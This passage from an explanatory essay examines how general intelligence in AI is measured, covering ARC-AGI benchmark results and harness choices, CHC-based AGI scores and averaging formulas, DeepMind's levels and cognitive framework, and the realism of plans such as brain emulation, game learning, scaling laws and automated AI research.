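| Later AI scores | 87.5% in December 2024 | 54% in December 2025; 91.25% in December 2026 | 99.9% in September 2026 |

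ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years. Large language models did badly on it until OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5% using a great deal of computing. ARC Prize (2025) says the benchmark showed exactly when such reasoning systems arrived. The claim is reasonable, since scores on many other benchmarks had been rising steadily and gave less sign of a change.

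Scores rose faster on the second version. IntuitionLabs lists 52.9% and 54.2% for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That same month, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the startup Poetiq added its own software to GPT-5.2 and reached 75% on the public puzzles, well above the human average. Competition entries improved more slowly because they have to run offline on limited hardware. The best entry in 2025 scored 24%. In December 2026, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%.

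Many of these systems use what the organization's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls a *refinement loop*. The system writes a program that might express the rule, runs it on the example grids, and revises it if the results are wrong. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a late entry that used a freely available Chinese model. Several independent agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspects and corrects their answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together rather than to any single component.

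These scores don't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his formula also accounts for how much knowledge and experience went into the systems. *ARC Prize 2025* found that the leading models' reasoning was still limited by what their training data covered, and warned that this led to new kinds of overfitting. Vakde's much lower scores are more informative in this respect, because he trained a small model from scratch on nothing but ARC puzzles, without seeing the test answers. Training took an hour and a half and cost 67 cents, and the model solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. A large model may score twice as high after training on much of the internet and thousands of artificial ARC puzzles, and outsiders usually can't find out how many of those puzzles were used.

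### Games without instructions

Human designers built hundreds of levels across 135 games for ARC-AGI-3. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and carry what they learn into harder levels. Elektrine's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, a repost of the launch announcement, reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. Later that spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

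Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because each action gives the system some experience with the game. If people finish a level in 30 actions and a system takes 300, it gets only a small part of the credit. But the count leaves out any practice before the test, and a company could have trained its model on a million similar games. ARC Prize tries to limit this advantage by keeping some games private and by requiring only basic knowledge that most people have.

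The human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would get a perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public who were not picked for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This leaves out people who gave up, and about half of those who finished needed more actions.

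### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's method of condensing long conversations. Neither harness gives the model hints about the games. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, on games it had not published.

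| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | **62.7%** | 98.6% | 36 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** | 45 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
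| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 62 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two famous figures, in bold, come from different effort levels. When both harnesses are set to "high", the gap between them is 45 points instead of 37. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. Astra's best-known comparison with people is that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That result comes from the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%.

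OpenAI's launch announcement gave only the 99.9%. OpenAI had argued for this kind of harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games. When they let the model retain its reasoning and condense long conversations, its score tripled. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

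The comparison with people supports OpenAI here. If a person playing a puzzle game forgot everything after each move except what they had written on a card, they would probably play much worse than usual, and we would blame their memory, not their ability to work out rules. ARC Prize's human players had no such handicap. Customers can also use Astra with its reasoning preserved, so the higher score better reflects the performance they would get.

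ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which allows a fair comparison, and because a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The first is a strong reason to keep publishing the lower score. If each company's model gets a different memory system, a difference in scores might come from either the memory or the model. Outsiders also can't see what the preserved reasoning contains. The second reason is weaker, because a system could learn anything a person can and still need a working memory, as people do.

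Constantin (2026) takes the skeptical side in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The title goes too far, because even with the Standard harness, Astra scored more than 100 times as high as GPT-5.5 had in the spring. The harness explains the gap between Astra's two scores, but the model must explain most of the improvement since the spring. ARC Prize will now report and label both kinds of result, which is better than choosing one.

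ARC Prize tried a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize doesn't compare these results with human results, because its human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

The costs are just as hard to compare. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, on the grounds that true intelligence solves problems with minimal resources. Its human players received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. But ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity equivalent of running a brain for one session would cost about 0.6 cents. The $115 fee is about 19,000 times that amount, so how expensive people look depends on which figure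 is used.

### Newer scores

Faisal reports these results from ARC Prize's announcement of December 4, 2026:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model with a perfect score, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the Standard harness. People who disagree about which harness to use can therefore disagree about which system is best, just as they can with Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine. With a harness, though, both sides can see the test conditions and repeat the test.

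Memory also mattered in the offline competition. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts for each game. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for a paper on a system that can search a complete record of what it has seen and done.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

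ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Someone learning to manage a restaurant has none of these advantages. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks.

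The result is still evidence against ARC Prize's prediction, made before the launch, that machines would remain less efficient than people. ARC Prize expected that an AI able to finish a game might still need far more exploration than a person, but Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, on average. In its notes, it recorded the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. This looks much more like working out how a game operates than trying moves at random.

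ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. When machines close the gap on one version of its test, it builds another. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and each version is a well-specified target with a score that outsiders can check. But the series has no defined end, because nobody can say in advance how many more versions there will be. If the designers couldn't think of a new test, that might also mean only that they had run out of ideas.

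ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can both apply known ideas and invent new ones. Most people rarely invent new ideas, so ARC Prize may have to decide whether 500 members of the public are still the right comparison.

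## Can general intelligence be measured against human abilities?

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and some AI researchers would rather adapt those tests than look for neutral ones. They then have to decide which abilities count, how to combine the scores, and which people to compare the machine with.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists built the theory by giving many tests to many people and looking for tests on which the same people did well. People who are good at repeating digits, for example, also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, so both tests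 belong under working memory.

The table gives an example task for each of the ten abilities and the points, out of ten, that two OpenAI models earned.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying six bags of nine | 4 | 10 |
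| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the end of a draft novel read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
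| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The most useful part of this result is GPT-5's jagged profile, which has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The total depends on how points are assigned. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability 10% of the total to reward breadth, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The points within each ability are harder to defend, since planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

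Even the number of abilities affects the total. Older versions of CHC theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If we combine them again and weight the nine resulting abilities equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 61%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten abilities to two, accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new situations. That suits the paper's purpose of modeling how using AI might affect people's thinking, but it would hide the zero for memory.

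Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. The definition stays useful even if a company trains its model on a particular dataset, but two honest graders could give the same model different scores. A company that promised an AGI score of 90% would still have to specify which questions it would use and who would grade the answers.

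A score of 100% also means more than "well-educated" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents mastery of all ten areas, not just a college degree. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without scores from actual graduates, we can't tell whether a typical one would get 95% or 75%, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it was 57% of the way to an ordinary graduate's abilities.

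In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no official score for a 2026 model appears to exist. Some of GPT-5's scores probably no longer describe the best models. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on discovering hidden rules from feedback, and Astra has since done something similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But one ability isn't enough to calculate a new total.

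### How much should one weakness matter?

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the other. Its overall score depends on how we average the ten.

| Average | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the ten scores and divide by ten | 82% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | 72% |
| Harmonic mean | Divide each score into 1, add the results, and divide ten by the total | 50% |

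A system with 82% on every ability would get 82% by all three methods. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which treats the two systems as equal because it lets strengths make up for a weakness. They warn, however, that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the penalty for unevenness into the score. All three averages come from one formula:

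AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value of p. The system with nine scores of 90% and one of 10% gets a coherence score of about 70%.

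The measure lowers the published scores a great deal. Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | **7%** |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | **24%** |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because the mean multiplies its ten scores together and one of them, a memory score, is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a very small positive number. The published results match a replacement of about 0.0001%. Using 1% instead raises the geometric mean from 16% to 39% and the coherence score from 24% to 36%. No memory test is precise enough to tell 0.0001% from 1%, so the 12-point difference in the coherence score comes from the choice of replacement value.

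Fourati also considers a future model that keeps GPT-5's other scores but raises memory storage from 0% to 30%. Its ordinary average would rise by only three points, to 61%, while its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. That may be fair if the lack of lasting memory is what holds these models back, but the coherence score would rise just as much for the same improvement in any other ability that started at zero.

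Fourati supports the coherence scores by noting that they are closer than the ordinary averages to results on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 got about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 got about 6% on a hard set of reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it. Scores on a slightly easier set of puzzles would have matched the ordinary average instead.

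People with one severe weakness are a better check on the formula. A deaf adult with full marks on the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a coherence score of about 38%, yet few people would doubt that this person has general intelligence. Severe memory loss may be different. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories, and he needed care for the rest of his life even though his IQ was still above average. A single rule for all ten abilities can't give sensible results in both cases, which is a good reason to look at the separate ability scores before the total.

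### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted systems by breadth and performance in a 2023 paper, and rated performance by level rather than percentage.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None, as with an ordinary calculator |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3: Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
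| 4: Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means the comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's written English with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the "Competent" level matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that Morris and colleagues placed the language models of the time one level below it.

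Levels make it easier to describe a system that is good at some things and poor at others, but Morris and colleagues didn't publish a list of tasks or say how many tasks count as "most". If a system beats the median skilled adult on 60 of 100 tasks, its developer might rate it Competent while a critic rates it Emerging.

### The 2026 cognitive framework

Three years later, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, set out how to collect the missing comparisons. They list ten *faculties*, or broad kinds of mental ability:

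- **Perception:** taking in information from images, sound or text
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** keeping information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
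- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching strategy
- **Problem solving:** finding solutions in particular subjects
- **Social cognition:** understanding other people and responding suitably

The last two faculties combine several of the others. Mathematics, which makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, is not a separate faculty here. Burnell and colleagues want to measure speed across all the faculties instead of making it a separate one, because speed depends partly on hardware.

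Testers would give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and several formats. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. If 1,000 people take the memory tasks and the system does better than 300 of them, it is at the 30th percentile for memory.

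Percentiles make clear how a system compares with real people, which Hendrycks and colleagues' score does not. They are harder to measure at the top. In a sample of 500 people, only five are above the 99th percentile, so a few unusually good or tired volunteers could shift that threshold. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report how much a system's results vary when it repeats a task.

So far they have published profiles only for three hypothetical systems. No one appears to have run the whole procedure on a real model, partly because good tests for several faculties didn't exist.

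### The contest for new tests

Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's data science site, to fill the largest gaps. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026, to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Prizes totaled $200,000, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000.

Turn Bench, one of the winners for executive functions, is a set of simple games that its designer describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon the farm. In one game, the model Claude Haiku wrote that building the farm had been a critical mistake, then wrote "I must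 finish what I started" and kept building.

The other games are simplified Pokémon battles in which the player has to find out which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns retrying the alternatives. Soon after that, the game reversed the match-ups, and the model didn't explore again.

These games give outsiders something specific to examine, and "failed to change plans" is a more useful finding than a low total score. But the designer tried the games on only five people, all of whom found them easy, and that sample is too small to show how a model compares with adults in general. The designer also concedes that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work and that its results may not hold when the prompt changes.

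Little information is available about the other winners. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, and that commenters on the forum Hacker News called another winning entry obvious "AI slop". The piece doesn't examine that entry's test, which could be good even if AI wrote the entry. But if the commenters are right, the judges may not have read the entries carefully.

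Google DeepMind opened another contest in November, this time for tasks that leading models still fail. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that it offers $50,000 in prizes over three weeks. The contest accompanies Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of easy questions. That benchmark measures whether models are right every time, but it doesn't supply the representative human scores that the framework needs.

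### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

A test that works well on people may have little construct validity for machines. Psychologists ask people to repeat a string of digits backwards because those who do well tend to do well at other tasks that rely on working memory. A language model can look back at the digits in its input, so a perfect score may only show that it can copy text in reverse.

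CHC theory as a whole has the same problem. Psychologists found its ten or so abilities by studying how people differ from one another, and that research doesn't show that machines' abilities fall into the same groups.

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) shows how widely scores can differ between the groups. The researchers gave models tests modeled on a standard IQ test for children and scored them against children's norms, where 100 is average and about two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. The table converts GPT-5.4's results to that scale.

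| Tests | Compared with age 7 | Compared with age 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal knowledge | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
| Visual and on-the-spot reasoning | 70 | 52 |
| Processing speed | 79 | 68 |
| **Overall IQ** | **131** | **103** |

The overall score puts GPT-5.4 in the top 2% of seven-year-olds, while its visual reasoning is near the bottom 2%. A teacher who knew only that a child had an IQ of 131 could make sensible guesses about what that child could do, but the same guesses about GPT-5.4 would often be wrong.

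*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) calls Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory and language models incompatible. It also converts models' results to IQs, based on how far each score is from the human average. Anyone can do this calculation for any system that answers questions, so the resulting IQ doesn't show that the system has the ability the test measures in people.

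Defenders of human tests have a good reply for individual tasks. Burnell and colleagues say they care about what a system can do, not how it does it. An assistant that can't recall the grocery list it heard yesterday is unreliable for that task, whatever theory of memory is right. The argument works less well for successes, because recalling the list doesn't show that the assistant would remember a promise made at a meeting last month.

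Success on a test is better evidence of an ability when testers vary the task. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or substituting similar ones, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. A model that passes twenty quite different memory tests is less likely to be relying on a trick that works for only one.

Some evidence suggests that machines' abilities are also correlated with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found that the capabilities of various AI systems are highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. So a model that is good at one kind of test will often be good at others, as with people. However, this may only show that companies with more computing power improve everything at once. It doesn't mean that the same ability produces all the scores, or that a model's strengths predict its weaknesses.

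The best reply would be to show that the profiles predict something. Turn Bench's designer notes that decades of research connect people's test results with success at work, but that little such research exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish these connections. They could measure the ten faculties in twenty models, predict which models will do well at particular freelance jobs, and then have the models do the jobs. The human category of planning would prove useful if high planning scores went with success on long projects, unless a plain average of unrelated benchmarks predicted that success just as well.

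### Does a notebook count as memory?

Even people who accept the tests disagree about what the tests should measure. Many AI products make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by saving notes in files, searching them later and adding what they find to the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think long inputs and searches can hide a missing ability and will not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

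Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what customers use and outsiders often can't separate its parts. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test, since a system that searches the web for historical dates isn't showing that it remembers them. They therefore suggest deciding which tools to allow for each test, and giving the human volunteers the same ones.

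When choosing an assistant, it makes sense to test the whole system, including any notes it saves. If the assistant recalls a customer's instructions after a month, where it stored them hardly matters. The notes do matter when testing whether models can learn from experience as people do, because reading about a skill isn't always enough to acquire it. A person who reads a page about riding a bicycle, for example, still can't ride one. Reporting results with and without the notes would cover both uses.

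### Which people should the machine match?

Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves three things unspecified: which people, which tasks, and what help and effort to allow. The choice of people alone can reverse a result. Suppose a system translates a letter from Portuguese with a few clumsy sentences. It would beat nearly everyone in a sample drawn from the whole world, because most people don't know Portuguese, but it might come last among professional translators.

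Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It takes the phrase "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks and colleagues but failed under their definition, because matching that adult across all ten abilities is much harder than outperforming them on many tasks.

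People who already do a job are the right comparison for deciding whether a system can do it. General intelligence isn't a job, and people without a degree or even a high school education plainly have it. Burnell and colleagues exclude people without a high school education because they want to test abilities that usually develop through schooling. Excluding them is convenient for testers, but it sets the standard higher than what a person needs to have general intelligence.

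Their sample also shows why "the median person" can mislead. Burnell and colleagues say a system has significant weaknesses if it falls below the median on even one faculty. Most people would have significant weaknesses by this standard. If people's scores followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one in eleven people would be above the median on all ten faculties. A typical person's weakest faculty would be at about the 14th percentile.

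Testers could use the same human data to set a fairer standard. They could find each volunteer's weakest faculty, then count how many volunteers have a weakest faculty at least as weak as the system's. By this standard, a system whose worst result was at the 14th percentile would be about as even in its abilities as an ordinary person, while one at the 1st percentile for memory would still be unusual.

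## What makes a plan for reaching AGI realistic?

A company can set a fair human standard without knowing how to reach it. A realistic plan also needs steps that people know how to take, results the team predicts in advance, enough money and equipment for those steps, and a point at which to stop.

The Human Genome Project came close to having all of these. When it began in 1990, biologists could already read DNA, but far too slowly and expensively to read a whole human genome. The planners asked for about $3 billion over 15 years and set five-year goals. They ran pilot projects before most of the sequencing, which gave funders a chance to change course. The project finished in 2003.

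No plan for AGI can include every step, because nobody knows them all. A team can still be realistic if it says which steps are missing and looks early for evidence that they are possible.

| Plan | Steps | Results predicted in advance | Resources | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a human brain | Scan, translate, simulate; nobody can yet do the first two for a human brain | Small animals before people | Estimates for each level of detail | If no affordable level of detail is enough |
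| Learn many games | Clear for games, missing for everything else | Game scores; a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | Ample once Google bought DeepMind in 2014 | Not stated |
| Scale up language models | Known | Prediction error, quite accurately | Grow steeply | Not stated, though a missed prediction would show quickly |
| Automate AI research | Known for well-defined tasks | An AI intern by September 2026, an AI researcher by March 2028 | Very large | Stated for danger, not for lack of progress |

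### Copying a human brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University worked out what it would take to copy a brain into a computer. Engineers might be able to do this without understanding how intelligence works, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. Sandberg and Bostrom described three stages:

1. **Scanning:** Technicians cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show every connection.
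2. **Translation:** Software turns the pictures into a model of every neuron, including how strongly each connection acts.
3. **Simulation:** A computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

They didn't know how much detail the model would need, so they estimated the requirements for a range of levels. Running a human brain in real time would take about 10^18 calculations per second if a fairly simple model of each neuron were enough, and about 10^22 if the model had to include the electrical behavior of each neuron's branches. They also noted that the plan depends on the assumption that everything below some level of detail can safely be left out. If single molecules mattered, no foreseeable computer would be large enough.

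Critics of this plan can see which stage is furthest behind. The supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 calculations per second in 2022, so computing power no longer rules out the simpler model, but the state of scanning still does. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Translating a scan into a working model may be even harder. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but decades later modelers still couldn't reproduce everything a living worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts.

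The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in a 2009 talk that people could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched his Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years and a simulated human brain as its best-known goal. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticizing its narrow approach and its management. Markram lost his leading role the next year, and the project shifted toward databases and computing tools for neuroscience. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, with a detailed brain atlas and a shared research platform but no simulated human brain.

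In 2015 Markram's separate Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's brain. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. To reach that scale by 2023, his team would have had to double the number of neurons every four and a half months and also find out how to connect them. A funder who had first asked for a working simulation of a worm would have found the weak step in the plan for far less money.

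### Learning to play many games

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, described its mission as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. Its researchers worked on the first step largely through games, which produce scores automatically and can run thousands of times a day.

In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg what milestone would make him expect human-level AI within five years. He found the question difficult but suggested a machine that could learn "a really wide range of games" from what it sees on the screen and carry its understanding from one game to another.

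The first half of Legg's milestone is fairly easy to check. In 2015 DeepMind reported that a program had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen, and in 2020 its successor Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard set. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so nothing the program learned in one game helped it with the next. Someone who looked only at the range of games could have declared the milestone met in 2020 and expected human-level AI by 2025. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the milestone better because one model plays all the unfamiliar games, although it learned much of what it uses in them from text.

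On the last day of 2011, Legg wrote that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. He left his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average.

When the eight years were up, one reader checked the forecast and found rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but knew of no system that combined them. Later readers thought that DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022, confirmed the forecast. Gato was a single network that played Atari games, described pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. One reader guessed that a serious effort could have produced such a system in 2019.

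The forecast failed by Legg's own terms, because Gato came more than two years late and didn't process sound. The claim that someone could have built it in time resembles Goertzel's defense of OpenCog but is more believable, because DeepMind built Gato from a kind of network that already existed in 2019. Legg was also right about the direction of progress, and he was off by two or three years in eight, which is a much better result than Simon's with chess.

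DeepMind could measure its progress at games, but its plan for AGI lacked a tested account of how skill at games would lead to other abilities, such as writing a letter. The first broadly capable systems came instead from predicting text. DeepMind's main method for games was *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward, and this method later became an important part of training those systems.

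### Scaling up language models

Companies that train language models can predict one important result, the model's loss (its prediction error), before they pay for the training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues worked out how quickly loss falls as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Ten times as much computing power lowered the loss by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power.

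Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the calculation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 smaller models and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

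DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher. The formula implied that a smaller model trained on more text, with roughly the same computing power, would do better, so the researchers built one called Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of training text | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.084 |
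| Loss due to limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| **Predicted loss, including the 1.69** | **1.993** | **1.937** |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. Other researchers later found that the published constants didn't fit the data as well as they should, so their third decimal place means little. But the advice to train on more text was sound.

The formula doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. A loss of 1.993 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 13.6%, and a loss of 1.937 corresponds to 14.4%. Nobody could have worked out from those numbers that the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, would rise from 60% to 67.5%. Loss is an average over every token, and a given ability doesn't affect most of them. If knowing how to multiply affects one token in a million, a model can learn it with no visible change in its loss.

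OpenAI tested such predictions when it trained GPT-4, released in 2023. It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a group of programming problems fairly well. But extending the trend from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction for a task that asked models to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, yet GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

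Scaling is therefore a realistic plan for lowering loss, as long as the resources last. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, a company with 10,000 times Chinchilla's computing power would train on 100 times as much text, or 140 trillion tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written roughly 300 trillion tokens of public text. As a plan for AGI, scaling has no defined endpoint, because no particular loss amounts to general intelligence.

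### Giving the research to AI

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals based on the work an AI can do instead of its loss. The company expected to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). The plan is attractive for the same reason as the Singularity Institute's seed AI: if AI could do AI research, people wouldn't have to know all the remaining steps themselves. But it leaves the hardest steps to a machine that doesn't exist yet.

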